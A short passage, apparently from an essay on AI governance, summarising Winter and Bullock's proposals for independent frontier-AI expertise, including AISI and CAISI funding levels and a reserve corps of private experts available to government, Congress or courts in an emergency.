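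All these measures need people who understand frontier AI and do not work for its developers. Winter and Bullock say that Britain's AISI gets about ten times as much money as CAISI, its American counterpart, and that even this is far too little. They propose a reserve corps of private experts whom the American government could call on in an emergency. If the emergency were a national project, its leaders would also want to hire these experts, so some would have to remain free to advise Congress or a court.
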